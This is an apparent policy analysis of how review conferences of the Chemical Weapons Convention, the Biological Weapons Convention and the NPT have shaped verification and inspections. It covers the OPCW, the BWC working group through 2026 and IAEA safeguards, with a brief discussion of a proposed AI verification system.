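The 2013 review conference was the last to agree on a final document. That July, the Council asked OPCW staff to track what the document called for, and they have done so in a table of tasks. The OPCW's *Updated Matrix of Actionable Items Identified at the Third Review Conference* (2019) covers the period up to August 2019 and lists, for each task, who is responsible, what has happened since 2013 and whether an earlier conference made the same request.

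Its entries on overdue declarations show how little such a request can achieve. The conference called on states that had not yet submitted their initial declarations to do so "as a matter of urgency". The 2008 conference had made a similar call, but the 2019 table still assigned the task to member states and listed no follow-up.

A companion request asked the staff to help these states and to keep the Council informed of progress. The entry for this request lists a first report from May 2013, weeks after the conference, and many more over the following years, some of them about Syria's declaration. It describes the task as continuing and gives no completion date.

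The difference arose because OPCW staff could carry out a request for help and reports almost at once, but the conference could not make governments submit their declarations. This work was also part of the staff's normal duties, so they might well have done it without the request. Neither entry introduced a new way of checking compliance.

### Why there was no final document in 2018 or 2023

The attribution dispute continued at the review conference of November 2018. Delegates could not agree on how to describe chemical attacks in Syria, the work of the joint OPCW–UN body or the new attribution mandate. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018) that Syria opposed any reference to the joint body's findings. The states that had lost the vote in June again argued that attribution required an amendment conference.

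The June decision had asked the Director-General to prepare options for strengthening the Secretariat's verification tools and to report on them to the review conference. The conference produced no final document, so it could not endorse any of the options.

The parties prepared more thoroughly for the 2023 conference. A working group met 22 times between June 2022 and April 2023 and reached broad agreement on large parts of a draft, according to Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*. Political differences remained on some verification issues. At the conference, delegates made further progress on industry verification. Zabalgoitia Trejo (2023), in *Report by the Chairperson of the Committee of the Whole*, credited the diplomats leading the talks with producing agreed language on almost all the paragraphs in a group of topics that included industry verification.

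The conference did not adopt those paragraphs or the rest of the document. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reports that Russia and Syria blocked the document because it mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons. Russia's delegation also repeated its objection to the 2018 decision. No one called a vote, and the parties adopted only a procedural report.

The conference chair, Henk Cor van der Kwast, blamed the failure on a lack of time, since governments had allowed only one week. But Jakob notes that he announced the failure on the second-to-last day, when there was still time to talk. The 2018 conference had more time and failed over the same dispute, so a longer meeting would probably not have helped.

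The conference also did not address the limits of the chemical lists, although Kelle had recommended that the parties use the 2023 review to reaffirm and clarify that the treaty covers unlisted chemicals too. Kelle also suggested that they discuss how to make the teams set up to deal with Syria part of the OPCW's regular work.

Even so, the loss for verification was probably modest. An annual session or the Council could adopt the same language on industry inspections. The Director-General also said in November 2023 that the common ground found during the review was already guiding governments' consultations and the Secretariat's work.

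### The work that went on regardless

The OPCW opened a new laboratory and training centre near The Hague in May 2023, three days before the review conference began. Planning started in 2017, and 56 member states and several other donors paid for the centre with voluntary contributions of €34.6 million. By September 2023 the laboratory was running at 90% of capacity. In its first year the centre hosted training for inspectors and tests of laboratories' skill in analysing toxins and tracing the source of chemicals.

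In 2021, on the advice of the Scientific Advisory Board, the Director-General set up a temporary group of experts to study how to investigate attacks with biological toxins such as ricin. The group held its last meeting in April 2023 and made 23 recommendations, including regular proficiency tests for laboratories that analyse toxins.

The Board had also written a report for the 2023 conference that recommended better ways to detect and identify unlisted or unknown chemicals, the kind of problem the Navalny case had exposed. The Director-General endorsed its recommendations in February, three months before the conference met. The review cycle helped here because it prompted the Board to produce a broad scientific assessment. The staff could then act on at least some of the advice without a final document.

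In 2026 an expert group recommended adding more data on unlisted but relevant chemicals to the main analytical database, according to the OPCW (2026). The group also specified which categories of data would be available to inspectors on site.

### The sixth conference

The next review conference is due in 2028 under the five-year cycle. The Council set up the working group for the 2023 conference a year in advance, so preparations would begin in 2027 on the same timetable.

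The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 may make it easier to agree on a text about past attacks in Syria. But Russia's legal objection to the 2018 decision does not depend on who governs Syria, and several delegations raised attribution again at the annual session in November 2025. If supporters try to extend the mandate to other countries, the sixth conference could face a broader version of the same dispute.

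## Why have biological weapons review conferences not produced a verification system?

The BWC has no council or staff like the OPCW's, which can change how inspections work even when a chemical weapons review conference fails. Any new way of checking compliance has therefore had to come from the parties, at a review conference or in a group they set up. In half a century they have agreed on a yearly exchange of information. They also negotiated an inspection treaty for more than six years but never adopted it. The working group they created in 2022 has proposed, as its main step on verification, that they set up another working group.

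### The yearly information returns

The confidence-building measures are the only lasting change that BWC review conferences have made in this area. At the 1986 conference the parties agreed to exchange information about their high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research and contacts between scientists. They widened the exchange in 1991. In 2011 they simplified the forms and dropped the one on scientific contacts. Governments now report on:

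- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and national biodefence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- their policy on publishing biological research
- the laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect
- any offensive or defensive biological weapons programmes since 1946
- plants that make vaccines for humans

The parties added the question about past programmes to the form in 1991, and Russia answered it in 1992 by acknowledging an offensive Soviet programme that had continued long after the treaty took effect.

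Only about half the parties typically send in their forms, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023) in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. The treaty had 183 parties in 2021, so roughly 90 governments send nothing in a typical year. The Implementation Support Unit collects the forms but does not check them, so a government with a secret weapons programme can leave it off.

The parties have revised the forms only once since 1991. In October 2025 the chair of the current working group proposed reviewing the measures in every five-year cycle, which in this case would speed up revision. The chair's draft report, which the group has since revised, would also let governments that struggle with the forms submit partial returns for now, and would offer them training.

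### From an expert study to a draft protocol

The 1991 conference also started the only serious attempt so far to add inspections to the treaty. It set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. These ranged from measures that require no access to a site, such as satellite imagery and the monitoring of scientific publications, to on-site measures such as interviews, the sampling of equipment and continuous monitoring.

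In September 1993 the experts concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work, but that some measures would be useful, especially in combination. For example, inspectors can visit a laboratory to compare its equipment with what it declared, and take samples that can reveal organisms the declaration left out.

The experts had no mandate to negotiate, so a majority of the parties asked for a special conference, which met in September 1994. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, later called the protocol. Many delegations hoped to have a text ready for the 1996 review conference, according to a United Nations paper from the special conference. The paper also lists some of the questions the group would face, such as whether to base particular measures on a list of dangerous agents.

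The group began work in January 1995 and missed the 1996 target. According to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), by 2001 it had a "rolling text" of the delegations' competing proposals and a "composite text" in which the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, suggested compromises. The composite text would have required governments to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

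### The US rejection and the suspended conference

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the text would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons. Mahley also argued that visits and declarations would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The United States objected to the whole approach, so further changes to the text could not have met its objection.

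Objections also came from some non-aligned states, which had rejected the way the chair put the composite text together. Most delegations were still willing to negotiate, but the group worked by consensus, so the US decision ended the talks. The group finished its last session in August without even agreeing on a report of its proceedings.

The fifth review conference opened that November. On its last day, 7 December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which many other parties wanted to keep. The conference's president suspended it for a year to prevent it from collapsing. When delegates returned in November 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings from 2003 to 2005 on subjects such as national laws, the security of dangerous pathogens and disease surveillance, but not on verification.

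The parties never formally ended the 1994 mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and their 2022 decision to set up the current working group expressly leaves it in place. The mandate has therefore been in force for more than 30 years, but the parties have not used it since 2001.

### Can anyone verify a ban on biological weapons?

Mahley argued in 2001 that inspections could give governments false confidence that others were complying with the treaty. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax bacteria, and many laboratories have good reasons to keep dangerous pathogens. A government does not need a large stockpile, because it can keep a small sample and grow more when it wants to. Inspectors could therefore find nothing wrong at a site where a government had broken the treaty a month earlier.

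The treaty's definition of what it bans also makes verification harder. Under its general purpose criterion, everything relevant to the treaty is banned unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this keeps the ban up to date, because it covers pathogens and toxins not yet discovered. But it also means that inspectors who identify an organism must still judge why the laboratory has it and whether the amount fits that purpose.

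Supporters of verification reply that, beyond a sample in a freezer, a weapons programme needs staff, equipment, money and usually tests, all of which inspectors can compare with what a government has declared. The best example is Iraq, where UN inspectors in the 1990s found that the country had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, after denying for four years that it had an offensive programme.

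Iraq is also an unusual case because it had lost a war and the Security Council had given the inspectors much wider powers than governments would accept in an ordinary treaty. Even with those powers, the inspectors took four years to get the admission.

The two sides disagree partly because they hold verification to different standards. Verification cannot prove that no country has a small secret programme, but it probably can make a large programme harder to hide and give other governments evidence to act on. The working group's draft uses a standard close to this less demanding one, "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". The chemical weapons treaty does not provide proof either, since its inspectors visit only a small share of declared plants each year.

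The sceptics' case has become stronger in one respect since 2001. The protocol relied on declarations and visits at known facilities, so it was best suited to detecting programmes large enough to need such facilities. As biotechnology tools become cheaper and more widely available, a dangerous project can be smaller and leave fewer traces. CBW Events noted after the 2022 conference that some compromises in the 2001 texts would not make sense today, but that many of the group's working papers remain useful, including South African papers on how to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

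Money is another constraint. The BWC's annual budget was about $1.8 million at the time of the 2022 conference, and 54 of the parties paid less than $100 each for 2021. An inspectorate of any size would need far more, and governments often pay their current small contributions late.

### What the 2022 conference dropped and passed on

By 2022 the US position had changed. In late 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, proposed a process to examine compliance that could lead to talks on verification. The United States also dropped its opposition to a body for international cooperation, which many developing countries wanted. These countries say that export controls and sanctions deny them equipment and materials for peaceful research, contrary to Article X of the treaty.

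Two days before the end of the ninth review conference, most delegations thought the draft on the table would strengthen the treaty more than anything in decades and open a path to verification, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. The draft of 15 December would have set up three bodies at once:

- a working group on strengthening the treaty
- an advisory group on international cooperation
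- a scientific advisory board

The final document, which the parties adopted the next day, kept only the working group. The parties decided to develop the other two bodies "with a view to establishing" them, and asked the working group to recommend how. Iran had long opposed a scientific board. Mackby and Katakam note that all three bodies could have begun substantive work immediately if the parties had established them all.

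The parties also dropped the draft's entire 14-page article-by-article review. The main obstacle was Russia's accusation that the United States was involved with biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russia wanted the document to address this and had proposed a group of experts to write guidelines for Security Council investigations under Article VI. Few governments supported the accusation, and delegates could not find wording on it that everyone would accept. The parties also removed proposals to get more governments to submit their yearly returns.

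The conference kept verification as one of the working group's seven topics. The group could consider "possible legally-binding measures", wording that did not commit any state to a treaty or rule anything out. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said that putting verification back on the agenda ended a 21-year deadlock. That is fair, but the conference did not decide how verification would work.

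### A working group that proposes another group

The conference gave the working group 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group missed that target. On the final evening of the December 2024 session, a single party undid that year's progress, according to an article that Longterm Wiki reposted. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a paper of possible elements in May 2025, a rolling text before the August session and a full draft report on 1 October.

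On verification, the October draft recommends that the parties set up an open-ended working group, meaning one that every party can join. Its task would be to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures", and the draft lists subjects for it to cover:

- approaches with and without access to sites
- mandatory declarations, aligned with the existing yearly returns
- ways to investigate suspected violations quickly while protecting state and commercial secrets
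- the possible creation of a dedicated organisation
- scientific developments that could make verification easier or harder
- training for verification experts in all regions

The draft also encourages governments to test possible measures with industry and report the results to the new group. This may be its most useful verification proposal, because trials could show how much an inspector learns from a visit and how much a company has to reveal. Governments could start these trials without waiting for a treaty.

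By February 2026 the parties agreed that the 2027 review conference should create the new group, but they disagreed about what it should do. Some held that verification requires legally binding measures, while others wanted a binding core supplemented by voluntary measures. The United States proposed limiting the work to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. Some wanted to include other prohibitions in the treaty, while others wanted verification to cover Article X as well, which would mean checking whether richer countries share technology as they promised.

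The August session brought these positions closer. The United States again raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India asked for any arrangements to apply equally to all parties. A Dutch diplomat led small-group talks and offered compromise wording based on Article I. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the week the parties had provisionally accepted nearly all the subjects on the new group's list.

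Even if the parties agreed to the whole October draft, the new group would not report until the eleventh review conference, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference earlier.

| Step | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Experts receive their mandate and study possible measures | September 1991 to September 1993 | 2 years |
| Parties prepare and hold a special conference | September 1993 to September 1994 | 1 year |
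| Ad Hoc Group negotiates, until the US rejection | January 1995 to July 2001 | 6½ years |
| No active process on verification | July 2001 to December 2022 | 21 years |
| Current working group prepares recommendations | December 2022 to December 2026 | 4 years |
| Proposed new group develops measures | 2027 to 2032 | About 5 years |

On this timetable, the parties would consider specific verification measures in 2032, about 41 years after they asked the VEREX experts to study them. Any binding treaty would still need ratification after that. At the August session, Ambassador Meyer suggested that the group look for decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately, so that they would not have to wait for the 2032 conference.

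### Scientific advice between conferences

The proposed science mechanism is further along than verification, because the group has been drafting the decision that would create it. The mechanism would have a Review Group, open to experts from all parties, and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts. Temporary groups could study particular topics at 60 days' notice, or sooner if their members agreed. In August the parties provisionally agreed that the Review Group would report to them annually and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this reporting schedule among the session's main advances.

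Throughout the talks, delegations debated how much should have to wait for a review conference, and the yearly report is a compromise. Some delegations had wanted only the review conference to consider the scientists' reports. Delegations also disagreed about who could create the temporary groups. Several governments feared that if only a review conference could create one, the scientists could wait up to five years before studying a new development. Others suggested leaving the decision to the annual meeting of the parties, or to a written procedure under which a group goes ahead unless a party objects.

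This stems from a disagreement about what the annual meetings should do. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the 2022 review conference decided to hold a three-day meeting every year until 2026. Some governments want these meetings to have the power to make decisions that keep the treaty up to date, while others want to keep such decisions for review conferences. There is a precedent for giving the annual meeting more to do. In 2016 the eighth review conference could not agree on a work programme and passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020.

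The talks have also lost expertise because of the long cycle. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. Three years later, CBW Events estimated that only a handful of the government representatives at the February session had received this training. The other trained diplomats had moved to new posts, and their successors were negotiating rules for a kind of body many of them had never dealt with.

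### The US proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an "AI verification system" that everyone could trust. He did not say in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it flagged a laboratory.

The proposal has had little visible effect on the negotiations. Meyer issued the October draft eight days after the speech, and its verification section does not mention AI. The proposed group's mandate on scientific developments would, however, allow it to study such a system. CBW Events' daily accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions cover US positions on the scope of verification, outside donors and the choice of experts, but describe no US proposal for an AI system.

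There is a reasonable case for using AI in this work. Software could compare the yearly returns with satellite images, trade records, and scientific papers and patents in many languages, and point human analysts to discrepancies. Much of this would need no access to laboratories, so it would avoid some of the risks to secrets that the United States raised in 2001. The work could start with information that is already public.

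However, a careful violator would leave little evidence in those records, and many innocent laboratories would look slightly odd. As a made-up example, suppose 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are breaking the treaty. A system that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 4 violators and about 200 innocent laboratories, so only about one in 51 flagged laboratories would be a real case. These accuracy figures are probably generous, because a system would have very few known secret programmes to learn from.

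Finding out which four were guilty would then take interviews, visits or samples. An AI system could therefore help inspectors decide where to look, as the OPCW's scores do, but the BWC has no inspectors. Governments would also have to trust whoever chose the data and trained the model. Russia and Iran are unlikely to accept an accusation based on a system under US control, and the United States would presumably reject one based on a Chinese system.

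### What can reach the 2027 conference

The working group's tenth and final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could receive the report and the parties could act on it without delay. The annual meeting of 14 to 16 December was to set the conference's dates.

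The group had provisionally settled most of its text before the session began. The share of the text with at least informal agreement rose from about 60% at the start of the February session to 75% at its end, and to 93.5% after the August session. But the report was further from completion than these figures suggest, because Meyer had set aside for later two of the most divisive subjects, the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting. Trade restrictions were also a problem because exporting countries want to decide for themselves which sales are too dangerous, while some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals.

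Agreement on each paragraph was also conditional on agreement to the whole report. A party that accepted all the verification text could still block the report over trade, and the verification text would then no longer count as agreed. CBW Events identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States had also held out on several points, including outside funding for the cooperation body and geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts.

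If the group adopts its report, the 2027 conference will receive recommendations for the verification group, the science mechanism, the cooperation body and a regular review of the yearly returns. The conference would have to approve these, again by consensus, before they took effect. Under the October draft, it would also expand the Implementation Support Unit from four staff to seven to handle the extra work.

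If the group fails, governments can still submit parts of the text to the conference as their own proposals, but without an agreed package behind them. Bencini warned in August that the process could collapse and return the parties to where they were in 2021. CBW Events doubts that many of them would then pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to mention the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an alternative forum. It contains no promise of technical cooperation, so governments could discuss scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks there without settling the dispute over Article X. But because the Protocol covers only use, routine checks on laboratories would still have to be agreed under the BWC.

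## Have nuclear review conferences changed how the IAEA inspects?

Unlike the BWC, which has no inspectors, the NPT relies on highly experienced ones, but they work for the IAEA and the treaty's review conferences cannot direct them.

The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, approves the model texts for safeguards agreements and each country's own agreement. It also decides whether a country has broken its agreement, by majority vote if necessary. The Board normally meets five times a year, and countries outside the NPT, such as India, can sit on it. The agency's staff choose what to inspect, take samples and measurements, and draw a conclusion about each country every year.

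### How safeguards changed after Iraq

Under the standard safeguards agreement, which follows a model from 1971, a country declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. For two decades, they mostly checked declared material at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working under a UN Security Council mandate found that Iraq, an NPT party with a safeguards agreement, had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly.

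The 1990 review conference ended without a final document, and the next was not due until 1995. In February 1992, the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency may request special inspections at undeclared sites, and it told governments to submit the designs of new nuclear facilities much earlier. A year later, the Director General requested a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council.

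In 1993 the IAEA's staff began a broader reform, Programme 93+2, which was meant to produce proposals within two years. Existing agreements allowed some of the methods they wanted, such as wiping surfaces in a facility and analysing the dust for traces of undeclared enrichment. The staff went ahead with these after presenting their plan to the Board in June 1995. The other methods needed new legal rights, which a committee of the Board negotiated from July 1996. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

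An additional protocol is a separate agreement between one country and the IAEA. It is closer to an amendment than to a new operating method because it needs the government's consent, except that it binds only those who accept it. A country with a protocol in force must declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors may also visit places with no declared nuclear material, normally at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already inspecting the site.

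IAEA staff later changed how they plan inspections. They used to apply the same criteria to every facility of a given type, so similar reactors received similar attention in every country. Under the newer approach, they start with the country, work out how it could obtain material for a weapon, and concentrate on the steps it would have to take. They first did this in the early 2000s for countries with an additional protocol and a good record. In 2013 and 2014, the Director General explained to the Board how the staff would extend the approach to every country under safeguards.

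### Did the conferences lead or follow?

At three review conferences since the discovery in Iraq, the parties have agreed on texts about safeguards. In 1995 they adopted a set of principles, known as Decision 2, without a vote. In 2000 they agreed on a full final document, and in 2010 they agreed on a plan of 64 actions, of which Actions 24 to 34 concern safeguards. The table compares these texts with the changes in Vienna.

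| Change in safeguards | Conference text before it | Conference text after it |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections and earlier design information, February 1992 | None; the 1990 conference failed | 1995, Decision 2, paragraph 11: governments should support Board decisions that strengthen safeguards |
| New sampling under existing agreements, June 1995 | The same paragraph 11, a month earlier | 2010, Action 32: repeats the support for such decisions |
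| Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 1995, paragraph 11: the IAEA should become better at detecting undeclared activities | 2000, section on Article III; 2010, paragraphs 15 to 18 and Action 28 |
| Framework for combining old and new methods, 2002 | 2000, section on Article III: looks forward to early completion of this work | 2010, paragraph 20 |
| Stricter rules for countries with very little nuclear material, September 2005 | None; the 2005 conference failed in May | 2010, Action 31 |
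| Country-level planning for all, 2013–14 | 2010, paragraph 20: welcomes the earlier work | None; no conference has agreed on a text since |

The conferences did not originate any of these methods. When a conference backed a method before the Board acted, the IAEA had already started work on it. Perhaps the clearest sign that the Board did not need a conference's help came in 2005. Countries with very little nuclear material had been exempt from most routine checks, and the Board narrowed that exemption four months after a review conference ended without agreement.

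The 1995 conference is the most likely to have influenced how the IAEA inspects. Paragraph 11 called for a greater ability to detect undeclared activities before the Board had decided what new rights inspectors should have. Governments that wanted a strong protocol could point out that the NPT's parties had already accepted its purpose. But the Board had backed the general direction of Programme 93+2 in March 1995, a month before the conference opened, so the parties were supporting a course the Board had already set.

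The conference probably mattered more as a deadline. The NPT's initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties had to decide how long to extend it. Governments that wanted an indefinite extension had a strong reason to show by then that the IAEA was fixing the weakness Iraq had exposed, and Programme 93+2, with its two-year timetable, was due to finish the same year. The parties did extend the treaty indefinitely, so no later conference has put governments under the pressure of a decision that large.

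The 2010 conference also supported country-level planning less than it appears to have. Paragraph 20 of the final document's review of the treaty welcomes such planning and its use, combined with other measures, in 47 countries. But that review opens with a note, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026), that makes the review the responsibility of the conference president and describes it as reflecting what took place "to the best of his knowledge". The parties agreed only on the action plan, which does not mention country-level planning.

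Even the president's account shows that support for the Additional Protocol narrowed. In 2000 the whole conference noted that the protocol's measures were becoming an integral part of the safeguards system. In 2010 the president attributed that view to "numerous States" (paragraph 17).

### Did governments accept the protocol because conferences asked them to?

Although the conferences could not change the IAEA's methods, they could urge governments to accept them. Action 28 of the 2010 plan encouraged all parties without an additional protocol to bring one into force as soon as possible. If the appeal worked, acceptance of the protocol should have risen.

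The number of countries applying an additional protocol kept rising after the 2010 appeal, but more slowly. According to paragraph 15 of the 2010 review, 102 countries were applying one, 13 years after the Board approved the model. By April 2026 the number had reached 144, and another 12 countries had signed but not ratified, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The average increase fell from nearly eight countries a year before the appeal to fewer than three a year after it.

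Some of the later growth was already in progress by the 2010 conference, when the Board had approved protocols for 133 countries, 31 more than were applying them. Up to 31 of the 42 countries added later could therefore have chosen to adopt a protocol before Action 28 existed.

These figures do not prove that the appeal had no effect. The most willing governments probably joined first, and the later pace might have been even slower without Action 28. Governments also had another reason to join. Since 2011, the main nuclear exporting countries have made an additional protocol, or a regional substitute, a condition for selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. This gives governments that want such imports a more concrete incentive than the conference's appeal does.

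The appeal does not seem to have persuaded the governments that object in principle. Brazil and Egypt had no protocol in 2010, when they joined the consensus on Action 28. In 2026 both still insisted that the conference describe the protocol as voluntary. A joint Brazilian-Argentine agency already inspects both of its member countries alongside the IAEA. Egypt, which spoke for the Arab Group, ties further safeguards obligations to progress on nuclear disarmament.

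Progress has been more complete on the basic safeguards agreements, which the NPT requires. Action 25 referred to 18 parties without one in force. The 2026 briefing book lists three: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. At the conference, the president named only Equatorial Guinea. By either count the gap has nearly closed, but here the conference was repeating a legal duty, and IAEA staff had spent years helping small countries meet it.

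### Three failures in a row

No NPT review conference has agreed on a substantive final document since 2010. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, summarise what went wrong each time:

- In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.
- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.
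- In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran.

The stated cause in these years was never an inspection method, but in 2026 delegates did disagree about what inspectors are supposed to look for, and the drafts changed as a result. The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated the first draft on 6 May, ten days into the conference, and four revisions followed. The table compares three of the five versions, mainly using passages that Soldier of the Pen's *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) sets side by side.

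| Subject | First draft | Third draft | Fifth and last draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's authority | The IAEA is the competent authority on safeguards | Adds that no action should undermine its authority | Omits the addition; asks governments for political, technical and financial support |
| Iran | Concern at the Board's finding of non-compliance; support for diplomacy; call for cooperation over undeclared material | Keeps the diplomacy and the cooperation, but not the Board's finding | Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", in a paragraph still in brackets |
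| Additional Protocol | Together with a safeguards agreement, the "enhanced verification standard" for countries that have both | Keeps the standard and calls joining a "voluntary, sovereign decision" | Drops the standard; keeps the voluntary decision and the encouragement to join |
| Attacks on nuclear sites | Notes concern at attacks on Iranian facilities; asks for maximum restraint | Urges all parties to refrain from attacking peaceful facilities, without naming Iran | Much the same |

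The drafts became less specific about verification as the conference went on. *Soldier of the Pen*, a blog on nuclear safeguards, describes the loss of the "enhanced verification standard" as especially regrettable. It supports going further and treating a safeguards agreement plus an additional protocol as the standard for every party without nuclear weapons.

A sentence mentioning technology also seems to have been dropped early in the drafting. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison of the drafts, quotes a paragraph from the first version saying that safeguards "should be assessed and evaluated regularly, including in light of technological developments", but does not show it in the second. Decision 2 of 1995 already contained the first half of that sentence, and the reference to technology would have been a modest addition.

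### What delegates disagreed about

On 18 May the delegates went through the third draft paragraph by paragraph. An automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, 2026) records three arguments about inspection.

Delegates first disputed whether an ordinary safeguards agreement covers undeclared material. Russia said that ordinary agreements did not provide for checks on undeclared activities, and that the additional protocols added this task later. It proposed deleting the passage that made the absence of such activities an aim of safeguards. Saudi Arabia also wanted references to undeclared material removed, because they might suggest that an ordinary agreement was not enough to meet the treaty's requirements. Japan and France wanted to keep the text.

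This reopened a question the Board had answered in the 1990s, when it confirmed that inspectors should check that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. Paragraph 13 of the 2010 review describes the purpose of safeguards in the same way.

States also disputed the status of the Additional Protocol. Japan, France and Australia wanted to delete the word "voluntary", since the draft already called joining a sovereign decision. France proposed adding that the IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. France took this wording from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, which Brazil and Egypt rejected as a source because IAEA member states had never agreed on it.

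Russia's remaining proposal was for the conference to state that serious changes to safeguards need approval by the agency's "policy-making organs", meaning the Board and the General Conference of all IAEA members. That would have given governments more control over how staff plan inspections for each country. Russia's delegate complained that IAEA staff had been reforming safeguards for 10 or 15 years without adequately explaining what the reforms meant for governments' rights and obligations. Iran asked the president to delete four other paragraphs on safeguards, arguing that such details belonged in Vienna.

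An agreed text could therefore have done harm as well as good, and inspectors were better off with no document than with one that included Russia's wording on undeclared activities. If the conference had adopted that wording, any government that wanted to refuse an inspection could have cited it as the parties' own reading of the treaty.

### The dispute between the United States and Iran

The argument over Iran began with the IAEA Board's June 2025 finding that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding, three voted against and 11 abstained. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities later that month, and attacked Iran again from February 2026.

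Many Western governments wanted the conference to repeat the Board's finding. Britain argued on 18 May that the treaty would lose credibility if the parties could not even recall the finding as a fact. Iran called the finding political and legally flawed, and objected that the Board had adopted it by a vote. Russia argued that no outcome document had ever discussed how a particular country was carrying out its safeguards agreement, though the 2000 document had recorded that the IAEA was unable to verify North Korea's initial declaration.

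Viet tried to find a compromise by removing first the Board's finding and then the call for cooperation over undeclared material. The fourth draft replaced them with a statement that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, judged this tougher in tone than the earlier versions but short of the condemnation that some Western and Gulf delegations had demanded. The paragraph also included a call for a prompt return to compliance, which did not name a country.

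According to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping the sentence and leaving out any condemnation of the attacks. Iran refused to accept a text that named it but not the countries that had bombed its safeguarded sites. On the last day, Viet decided not to put the draft to the conference, so neither government had to block it formally. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the US delegate said afterwards that the United States had been ready to accept the final version, and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage.

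By then the disputed sentence had little to do with inspection. Iran, as a party without nuclear weapons, already has a legal duty not to make or acquire them. Earlier drafts had called for Iran to cooperate over undeclared material at several locations, which inspectors needed.

The parties had handled a similar problem better in 2000. The United States and Iraq argued over Iraq's compliance until the end of that conference, then accepted a passage that set out what the IAEA had and had not been able to verify. In 2026 the disputed facts included one party's attacks on another, which made a purely technical account harder to agree on.

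### What inspectors lost

The failed review conferences did not reduce the IAEA's legal powers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the 2026 conference that the parties' commitments under the treaty remained in force. The safeguards agreements also remain in force. IAEA staff do not need a review conference to renew their mandate, and the agency's own Board and General Conference set its budget. The IAEA extended country-level planning during the years without a new final document, and the later additional protocols and most of the last basic safeguards agreements also date from those years.

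The inspectors lost mostly encouragement when the 2026 conference failed to agree on a text. The text would have repeated the appeals to accept the protocol and to fund the agency properly, but it would not have helped much with the hardest practical problem, accounting for nuclear material in a country under attack. *Soldier of the Pen* lists the lack of any call for action on safeguards in conflict zones among the draft's missed opportunities.

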